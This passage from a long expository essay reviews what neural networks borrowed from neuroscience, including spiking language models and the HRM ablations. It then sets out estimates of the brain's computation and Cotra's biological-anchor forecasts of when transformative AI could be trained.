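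Other proposals use the anatomy of neurons in the cortex, many of which have a branch that reaches towards the surface and receives signals from higher areas. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) models neurons that each compute their own error in this branch, as the difference between excitation from those areas and inhibition from neighbouring neurons. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) simulates a circuit that learns all the time, which avoids backpropagation's need to run the network forwards, store the results and then learn in a separate phase.

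These models show how a brain might do it, but experiments have only begun to test whether it does. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained mice to control a display with two intermingled groups of four or five neurons each. The researchers chose how each group's activity moved the display, so they knew what each cell needed to do. The signals in a cell's branches depended on which group it belonged to, whereas a general signal of success should have been the same for both groups. Disrupting the signals impaired learning. This is evidence for individual teaching signals, which backpropagation needs, but other learning methods need them too.

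Engineers did not copy backpropagation from the brain. If the brain turns out to use a version of it, engineers will have found it before neuroscientists did, as happened with temporal-difference learning.

### Spikes and the language models that use them

Ordinary artificial neurons send each other numbers, which can be thought of as the firing rates of real neurons. Spiking neural networks send pulses instead, as real neurons do. They appeal to engineers because they could use less energy, and a human brain runs on less than 20 watts. In an ordinary network, the receiving neuron has to multiply each number by a weight and add the result. In a spiking network, it only has to add the weight when a spike arrives, and can skip the step otherwise.

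A widely used estimate for older chips puts a multiplication with an addition at 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an addition by itself at 0.9. If a neuron uses s spikes on average to convey one number, the saving is

4.6 ÷ (0.9 × s).

With one spike, the spiking network uses about a fifth of the energy of an ordinary network, and with 0.3 spikes, about a seventeenth. With more than five spikes, it uses more energy than the ordinary network.

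This counts only arithmetic. By the same estimate, fetching a number from a computer's main memory takes several hundred picojoules, and a language model has to fetch its weights whether or not the neurons spike. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of nervous tissue, reduce this energy use by storing the weights beside the circuits that use them. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 simulated a million neurons on about 70 milliwatts. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons, about one hundredth as many as a human brain, and draws up to 2,600 watts, more than a hundred times the brain's power.

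Several groups have now built spiking language models. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) described two, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which presents their successor, reports that the 7-billion-parameter model cut energy use more than 40-fold in theory, and began answering over 100 times faster when given an input of four million tokens. The speedup probably comes mostly from a method that ordinary networks can also use, rather than from spikes. With this method, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the input's length, whereas a standard transformer compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the length.

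Other designs aim to use fewer spikes. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) converts a model's internal numbers into spikes in two steps, then reduces the number of spikes, and reports competitive performance. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) uses sparse spikes as gates inside a language model. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) limits each neuron to one spike at most. A neuron that fires only once can still convey a number through its timing, for example by firing earlier for a larger number.

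To find out whether spikes help a network learn, researchers would have to train a spiking model and an ordinary one from scratch with the same compute and compare their scores. Comparing a converted model with its original doesn't test this. The first SpikingBrain started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an ordinary model already trained on about 18 trillion tokens, and was then trained on about 150 billion more. More than 99% of its training data therefore went into a network without spikes. If the converted model scores as well as the original, the result shows that spikes can express what an ordinary network has learned.

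Even in a comparison from scratch, counting operations could mislead, because a spike-triggered addition uses less energy than a FLOP in an ordinary network. It would be fairer to measure the electricity each finished model uses on the chip that suits it best. For now, spikes seem unnecessary for producing good text, since no leading language model is known to use them, but they could still help produce it with less electricity.

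### Two tests of claimed resemblance

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which it said was inspired by how the brain processes information at several speeds. The model has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. With only 27 million parameters, it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

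ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles, investigated HRM. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on puzzles that were not publicly available, which is still impressive for so small a model. ARC Prize then ran a series of ablations.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Swap the two modules for an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
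| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | Rises by 13 points |
| Let it go through eight rounds instead of one | Doubles |
| Train it only on examples from the puzzles it will face | Falls from 41% to 31% |

The two modules gave the model its name and its biological story but contributed little to its performance. Even the five-point advantage may not be due to them, because the original model used more computation than the transformer, and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. Most of the gain came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for revision. Revising during training mattered most. A model trained with the loop scored more than 15 points higher than one trained without it, even when it had to answer without revising.

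An earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already had such a loop. This weakens the argument that the loop is biological too because brains are full of feedback and Sapient's paper presented it as recurrent connectivity. Later work supports the test's conclusion. ARC Prize gave its top paper award of 2025 to a system by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau that replaced the two modules with a single smaller network, kept the loop, and scored 45% with 7 million parameters. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also treats the split into two modules as inessential, and raised the original model's accuracy on hard sudoku from 54.5% to 96.9% by other means.

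Researchers also argue in the opposite direction, from networks to the brain. They train a network on a task, find something inside it that resembles the brain, and conclude that the brain evolved to do that task. Grid cells are a famous example. As an animal moves, each of these cells fires at many places that together form a regular triangular grid. In 2018 a DeepMind team that included Hassabis reported that grid-like units had emerged in a network trained to track its position from its own movements. Other groups found the same.

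In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on this task with different settings. Most learned to locate themselves within 10 centimetres in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, but few had even one unit that looked like a grid cell. Whether such units appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. Networks that gave ordinary coordinates didn't develop grids, and neither did networks whose output units each responded to one smooth patch of the arena. Grids appeared almost only when each output unit had an excitatory centre and an inhibitory ring of a very particular shape.

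The programmer also set the spacing of the grid by choosing how wide those patches were. In a real brain, grid cells come in groups, each with a spacing about 1.4 times the next smaller one, but the trained networks almost always produced only one group. Several earlier papers had described one formula for the output units while their code used another, and the formula in the papers didn't produce grids.

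Some of the criticized researchers replied that their theory had already predicted which outputs would yield grids. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) tested that theory's assumptions and concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin. Either way, learning to navigate was not enough to produce grid cells, and researchers would have found it very hard to discover them this way without already knowing what to look for.

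### How much credit the brain deserves

The table shows which parts of neural networks engineers took from biology, and how closely they copied it.

| Part | What engineers copied | Which came first | Use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of inputs | A much simplified mechanism | Biology | Universal |
| All-or-nothing spikes | A mechanism | Biology | Rare |
| Local receptive fields | A mechanism | Biology | Common in vision, no longer essential |
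| Shared weights | Nothing | Engineering | Very common |
| Temporal-difference learning | At most a functional principle, from animal behaviour | Animal experiments, then the algorithm, then dopamine | Common in reinforcement learning |
| Experience replay | At most a functional principle | Engineering, by its inventor's account | Common in reinforcement learning |
| Backpropagation | Nothing | Engineering | Nearly universal |

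Hassabis and colleagues would not mind that artificial networks leave out most of the brain's mechanisms. They wanted engineers to study the brain at the top two of Marr's levels, its computations and procedures, and considered the physical parts less relevant. They argue mainly that very few possible designs for a mind would work, so it makes sense to look closely at the one that does. They add that if the brain turns out to use an algorithm engineers already have, engineers have more reason to persist with it.

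Gershman agrees about that second use and considers it more realistic than inspiration. Inspiration is difficult because nobody can read a principle directly from recordings of neurons. Scientists have to know what kind of pattern they are looking for, and that knowledge has usually come from outside neuroscience. Information theory came from telephone engineering, and Fourier analysis from the study of heat. The grid-cell dispute is a warning about the second use too, since researchers who already know what the brain contains can unintentionally steer a network towards it.

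Some of the borrowings that Hassabis and colleagues list are also doubtful. They attribute dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, to the randomness of real neurons. But when its inventors described it at length in 2014, they compared it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work only together. Hassabis and colleagues also say that human attention, which moves from one thing to the next, inspired the attention mechanisms in networks. The transformer's version, unlike a person reading, processes every token at once.

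"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence", published in 2017, predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become increasingly indispensable to AI. That forecast has not done well so far. The paper described several new designs that drew on neuroscience, including a network with a separate working memory and a method that protects old knowledge by making important weights harder to change. Neither is a standard part of today's language models, which are typically built on the transformer. Google researchers had published the transformer a month before the paper appeared, and had designed it to translate text by processing a whole sentence in parallel on modern chips.

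Sutton (2019) offers an explanation for this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that over 70 years the most successful AI methods have been general ones that improve with more computation. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision kept building in their own ideas of how people think. This helped at first but later held them back, and search and learning on faster computers overtook their methods. Sutton thought convolution was one of the few built-in assumptions that had survived in vision, and the vision transformer relaxed it in 2020.

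Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* argues against programming in what people know or believe about their own minds. It is often read more broadly, as an argument against copying the brain. But a brain also learns most of what it knows, and Sutton wanted machines that "can discover like we can". Arguably, the method that made the best use of computation even came from biology, since networks of simplified neurons improved so much with scale. Sutton also chose his examples from fields where computation won, so they can't show how often built-in knowledge remains useful.

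If Sutton is broadly right, forecasters have good reason to ask how much computation is available and how much the brain uses. To compare the two, they first have to decide how many FLOP one spike equals, because a brain sends spikes and changes the chemistry of its synapses, while a network multiplies numbers.

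## How much computation the brain performs

Nobody can measure the brain's FLOP/s directly, so any figure is an estimate of the computing power enough to do what the brain does. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), for example, the roboticist Hans Moravec rated living things by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour.

Published estimates of the brain's computation run from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, mostly because they are based on different ideas of what a computer has to reproduce. Tracking every molecule takes far more computation than giving the same answers as a person, which allows the computer to skip any biological detail that doesn't affect those answers.

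These estimates also give an amount of computation that would be enough to match the brain, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*, compares this with counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough to cross the river, but a better-designed bridge might need far fewer. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts.

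### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that the orthodox view in AI in the early 1970s was that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and researchers lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Those computers performed about a million operations per second. Moravec tried to make one judge depth from pairs of images and found it far too slow even for that. By comparing the brain's switching operations with those of computer circuits, he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² operations per second.

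For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he replaced this rough count with an argument from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina processes each image before passing it on to the brain, and scientists understand its job unusually well. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each reports edges or movement in its own small patch of the view. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina handles about ten images per second. By Moravec's reckoning, a computer would therefore need

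10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ operations per second

to match it. Multiplying by the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina, which he took to be about 10,000, gave 10¹³ for the whole brain. In the 1990s Moravec scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so the figure rose to 10¹⁴.

Carlsmith compared several ways of scaling up the same retina figure:

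| Scale by | Brain compared with retina | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ times | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ times | 4 × 10¹² |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ times | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ times | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

The range for mass is wide because estimates of a retina's weight differ. Moravec used 0.02 grams, and another estimate is 0.4 grams. The problem with counting neurons is that about 80% of them are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's mass. Some people born without a cerebellum reportedly have only mildly impaired intelligence.

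The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate where a moving object will be and signal when an expected flash doesn't appear. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends down the optic nerve. These networks need roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s for each fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000, and scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But predicting spikes is a different task from finding edges, and the networks are probably larger than necessary. One of them needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process a patch of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier needs half as much to sort ten pictures per second into 1,000 categories, and each picture is about 20 times as large as the patch.

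### Counting synapses

A more common method is to count the signals that pass between neurons:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike.

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at every connection.

Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The table starts from 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, then changes one assumption at a time.

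| Change | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁴ |
| One spike every ten seconds | 10¹³ |
| Ten times as many synapses | 10¹⁵ |
| 100 FLOP per spike | 10¹⁶ |
| 200 spikes per second, to match Kurzweil's rate | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Update every synapse each millisecond, even without a spike | 10¹⁷ |

Kurzweil's rate is much too high to be an average. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but spikes take a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Rates measured from recordings can be higher because recordings tend to pick up the most active cells.

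One FLOP per spike is enough if the receiving neuron only has to add a weight to its total, as in a spiking neural network. A real synapse does more, because the channels that a spike opens take time to close and the synapse also learns. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for the way the spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, plus at least 10 for learning. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers both. Carlsmith's lowest assumptions give 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and his highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

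Neurons also have to "decide" when to fire. The brain has at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem too cheap to matter. But a program may have to recalculate each neuron's state a thousand times per second or more, whether or not a spike arrives. One simple model of a neuron needs about 13 FLOP for each millisecond, which comes to

13 × 1,000 × 10¹¹ = 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

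for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, needs 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in all. Carlsmith thinks that is more detail than the brain's abilities require, so he makes it the upper end for firing too.

Other ways of signalling, such as nitric oxide, probably add little to the brain's total computation, because most are slower or rarer than spikes, or act on whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons and do some signalling, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

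The true requirement could lie above or below Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which is not a margin of error. He started from one FLOP per spike and allowed up to 100 times as much for whatever that left out. He calls his choices of low and high values "neither principled nor fully independent".

### Checking the range by other methods

Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method, because it adds up the cost of modelling the brain's parts. He compared it with three others.

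The functional method starts from a machine that already does the job of some part of the brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith also tried it on the visual cortex. An image classifier that handles ten pictures per second uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Suppose that this job takes up 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and that the classifier would need 100 times as much computation to be as good as a person. The whole brain would then need

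10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

With other guesses, he got estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He admits that he made up several of these numbers and that the question may not make sense. The classifier may be no more comparable to a piece of cortex than a wheelbarrow is to some fraction of a horse's legs.

The limit method relies on physics. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

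20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

This would cap the FLOP/s needed if every useful step in the brain erased at least one bit and a computer could reproduce each step with one FLOP. Physics doesn't guarantee either condition, since a machine can in principle compute while erasing almost nothing. But the brain shows little sign of being that efficient. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

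The communication method compares how much information brains and computers move around. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike through a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and estimated that the brain takes 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ such steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers could perform about 500 to 600 FLOP per step. A brain with the same ratio would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. However, the brain's ratio may well differ, because building and running wires and arithmetic units takes quite different resources from growing and maintaining axons and synapses.

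Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. In 2020, ten leading AI chips could supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000, so if he was right, fast enough hardware was already affordable. But he isn't a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts he interviewed may have tended towards low estimates.

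### Why simulating a brain costs more than matching it

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, estimated what it would take to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures from their work:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons that spike | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemistry inside cells | 10²⁵ |
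| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, the consensus seemed to be that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, which would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Even the figure for spiking neurons is above Carlsmith's range, probably because it assumes that every synapse is updated at each time step, whether or not a spike arrives. Updating 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times per second takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at one FLOP per update.

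Simulating a brain can take far more computation than the task the brain is doing, because the simulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as the result. A computer can multiply two 32-bit numbers with one FLOP, but a person doing it in their head uses a great many spikes, which a simulation of their brain would have to reproduce.

We can see how large the difference might be by estimating a computer chip's performance as if the chip were a brain we didn't understand. The V100, a leading AI chip in 2020, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

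If counting synapses is like counting transistors, the brain's abilities might need much less than 10¹³ FLOP/s. Recordings provide some evidence for this. They suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable and the brain uses many of them to represent the same thing. A computer's parts are reliable, so it might need to track only those ten. Carlsmith says he would have investigated this possibility next if he'd had more time. But a model that simplifies too much might leave out something the brain needs, and then it would be irrelevant how little computation the model needs.

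### Computation inside the neuron

The best reason to expect a higher figure is that a single neuron may do much more than add up its inputs. Most inputs arrive on its dendrites, the branches that extend from the cell body. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can strengthen one another, and dendrites can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced spikes five to ten times as often as the cell body did.

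In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. An accurate network needed seven layers and about 10 million multiply-adds per millisecond. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, that is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

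This result doesn't show that each neuron does as much useful work as a seven-layer network. The researchers thought a smaller network might also succeed, and they were predicting voltages and spikes to the millisecond, which may be more precision than the brain needs. Predicting a hurricane may also take a supercomputer, as Carlsmith points out, but the hurricane can't do everything the supercomputer can. Beniaguev's group proposed a better test: teaching a real neuron a task that such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, the case for very high estimates would be much stronger.

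Dendrites might also be cheap to model, because they branch like a tree and each input feeds into only one branch. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes one FLOP, and the more complicated step that turns a total into an output takes 10. Without dendrites, the neuron needs 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 of the inputs and the cell body then combines their results, it needs

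10 × (100 + 10) + (10 + 10) = 1,120 FLOP,

which is only 11% more. But this counts every input at every step. A program that saves work by adding an input only when a spike arrives would save nothing on the branches if it still had to update them every millisecond. With hundreds of branches per neuron, dendrites could then raise the total 100-fold or more.

### Memory and communication

A computer with enough FLOP/s could still have too little memory, or move data too slowly, to run a brain-like program. For his figures, Carlsmith assumes that neither problem occurs. If each synapse stores about one byte, a brain holds 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes. A V100 holds about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes, so matching the brain's memory would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of them, although ten could supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Engineers could add cheaper memory outside the chips, but the chips might then be idle much of the time while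 data is transferred.

Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory he needed to store the synaptic weights in a brain simulation. His program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time-step, using extra computation to make up for the missing memory.

### Could a better design need less?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses an imaginary conversation with Moravec to argue that a builder who really understood intelligence could match the human mind with fewer FLOP/s than the brain uses.

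One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that neurons are slow. Few can fire more than about 200 times per second, so anything the brain does in half a second can take no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of operations at once, which can waste computation. For example, a computer can find a name in a sorted list of a million with only about 20 comparisons, by checking the middle name, discarding half the list and repeating. A machine that had to finish in one step would need to compare all million names at once. Chips can perform about a billion steps in a row every second, so a designer can choose the method that takes the least total computation. Yudkowsky adds that it is much easier to imitate noisy parts with precise ones than the reverse.

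He also argues that biology is inefficient, especially at complicated things it started doing recently. He estimates that the brain's computation uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires. But a brain can waste energy on each signal without sending more signals than it needs, so this is only indirect evidence about FLOP/s. The argument from slow neurons is stronger, though it doesn't show how much a designer could save. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's study, expected the brain to do at least some tasks with methods that use most of its resources and are close to the most efficient possible. An AGI that had to match the brain at those tasks would need about as much computation as the brain, whatever it saved elsewhere.

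Language models are some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. A model with 10¹¹ parameters can run on about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a hundredth of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, and models of that size can write working software. But unlike a brain, they don't have to control a body or keep learning from everything they do.

Yudkowsky describes what a builder with enough knowledge could do. A builder who knows less may need more computation than the brain uses, and Yudkowsky thinks we know almost nothing about how this requirement falls as knowledge grows. A forecaster who expects AGI to run on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s because the brain does therefore assumes that its designers will use computation about as well as evolution did.

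## From brain computation to a date for AGI

The simplest way to forecast AGI's arrival from the brain is to estimate how many FLOP/s the brain performs and work out when computers will match it. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* describes two such forecasts. In 1988 Moravec projected that supercomputers would reach his estimate for the brain, 10¹³ operations per second, by about 2010, and expected human-level AI around then. In 2001 Kurzweil used a higher estimate and expected a $1,000 computer to match a brain in 2023.

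Such forecasts don't need a very accurate estimate of the brain's computation, because computers improve exponentially. If their speed doubles every 18 months, an estimate that is 1,000 times too low (ten doublings) makes the date only 15 years too early. It is riskier to assume that somebody will soon have the right program once a computer is fast enough, because that leaves out the computation needed for training.

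### A lifetime of computation

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) therefore asked how much computation it would take to train a powerful enough model, and when somebody could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was forecasting transformative AI (TAI), AI that would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For simplicity, she imagined a single model with that effect. As Open Philanthropy noted when it published Carlsmith's study, estimates of the brain's FLOP/s play a different role here than in Moravec's forecast. They help set the size of the model, and a larger model takes more computation to train.

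Cotra tried several biological counterparts to training. The cheapest is one person's upbringing. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and takes 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach its most productive age, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is only about ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

Cotra thought a machine would need more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Machines learn from far more experience than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, and AlphaStar on 400,000 years of play. Babies may also start with some knowledge of faces, objects and language that evolution gave them. Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the total by 1,000, which gave a median of 10²⁷ FLOP.

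She then adjusted the forecast again to account for what companies had already tried. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, so if a little more computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it by 2020. Cotra ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted amounts up to 10²⁷. This raised the median of her lifetime-anchor forecast to 10²⁸ FLOP, about 10,000 times the biological figure it starts from.

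### Organs and their replacements

Cotra based her adjustments partly on a comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts by Paul Christiano. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* says that the adjustments vary between about 10 and 1,000 times, and credits the chart of the comparison to Danny Hernandez. These are some of Christiano's estimates:

| Invention and counterpart | Measure | How the invention compares |
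|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine and kidney | Energy used | 100 to 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart and heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel and plant | Share of sunlight captured | Better |
| Solar panel and plant | Time to repay the cost of making it | 10,000 times worse |
| V100 chip and brain | FLOP/s per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Camera sensor and eye | Performance for the power used | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |

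A dialysis machine draws about 2,500 watts for ten hours a week, or about 150 watts averaged over the week. Christiano guessed that a kidney uses half a watt, because kidneys make up about 0.5% of the body's mass and the body uses about 80 watts. By this rough estimate, the machine uses about 300 times as much power as a kidney.

He converted the solar panel's price into energy. A panel costs about $1 per watt of capacity, and $1 buys 20 kilowatt-hours at five cents each. One watt of panel needs 20,000 hours of full sun to produce that much, or 4,000 days at five hours a day. The fastest-growing water plants can double in half a day, which is 8,000 times as fast.

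Cotra concluded from this investigation that inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their biological counterparts, and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She thought running a brain was more like using energy, and raising one was more like manufacturing. Partly for this reason, she multiplied a lifetime's computation by 1,000, but assumed that a transformative model would need only ten times the brain's FLOP/s to run.

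The comparison only weakly supports either number. It covers few inventions, and the result depends heavily on the measure. A solar panel is better than a plant on one measure and 10,000 times worse on another, and engines would have beaten muscles if Christiano had included power-to-weight ratio. The row for the V100 also takes the brain's FLOP/s as given, so it can't confirm that figure. And most of the table measures energy or money, whereas Cotra needed to know how many more arithmetic operations a human design would take. A dialysis machine could waste a lot of electricity even if programmers used computation very efficiently.

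Cotra also checked her assumptions against animals. The assumptions implied that the best models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice, which she thought was not obviously wrong. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how she compared a StarCraft program with a honeybee and found them about equally impressive, and asks what they were impressive at.

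### Horizon length

Cotra gave most weight to three anchors that use the brain only to set the size of the model, and use experience with artificial neural networks to estimate how much computation training would take. She started with a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Based on existing networks, she estimated that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly as many as a brain has synapses.

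Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra's central estimate was

examples = 1,700 × parameters⁰·⁸,

which comes to about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or two per parameter. The total is then

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × examples.

Horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A prediction of the next word can be checked almost at once, but the results of running a company might take years to appear. If each example lasts a thousand times as long, training takes a thousand times as much computation.

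Cotra considered anything from one second to 32 years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into short, medium and long horizons, with midpoints of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. For the short horizon, the central figures give

10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP.

The medium horizon takes a thousand times as much, and the long horizon a million times as much.

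She took long horizons seriously because she thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Standard training methods were much less efficient and had not improved dramatically in decades, so researchers might have to train a model to become a good learner, as evolution did with animals. Evolution selected changes based on whether animals survived and reproduced, which took months or years.

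But engineers can shorten the wait in several ways. People can rate a model's actions immediately, just as a teacher can reward a child for doing homework without waiting to see how the child's career turns out. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into longer chains. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota learned to win games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of only about two minutes.

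A model would probably need a mixture of short and long examples, and their average length depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose 80% of the examples last one second, 80% of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average is then 15 minutes. If the share at each stage is 20% instead of 80%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation. Nobody knew the right share, and it could not be worked out from the brain's FLOP/s.

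### The genome and evolution

The genome anchor keeps the 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and the long horizon, but sets the model's parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10⁸. A genome is far too small to list the strength of every synapse, so evolution must have searched for compact instructions for growing a brain. If engineers could do the same, they would have about 400,000 times fewer parameters to train.

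Cotra doubted that they could do this soon. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at each step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks, and nobody knew how to design such a model. She also tested the idea on the smaller problem of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She estimated that this would cost about $200 million with an ordinary network, but less than $3 million if only a genome's worth of parameters mattered. Researchers had tried to build models that could learn this way and failed, which fits the higher estimate better. Alexander objected that a genome's size is a poor guide to what it produces, since one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours.

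The most expensive anchor covers all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Those appeared about 600 million years ago, which is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds and which Cotra rounded to 10¹⁶. For most of that time, she reasoned, the typical animal was tiny. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment and that each performed as much computation as a nematode worm, about 10⁴ FLOP/s. This gives

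10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Treating every animal as a worm has little effect on the total, even though some animals have large brains. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵.

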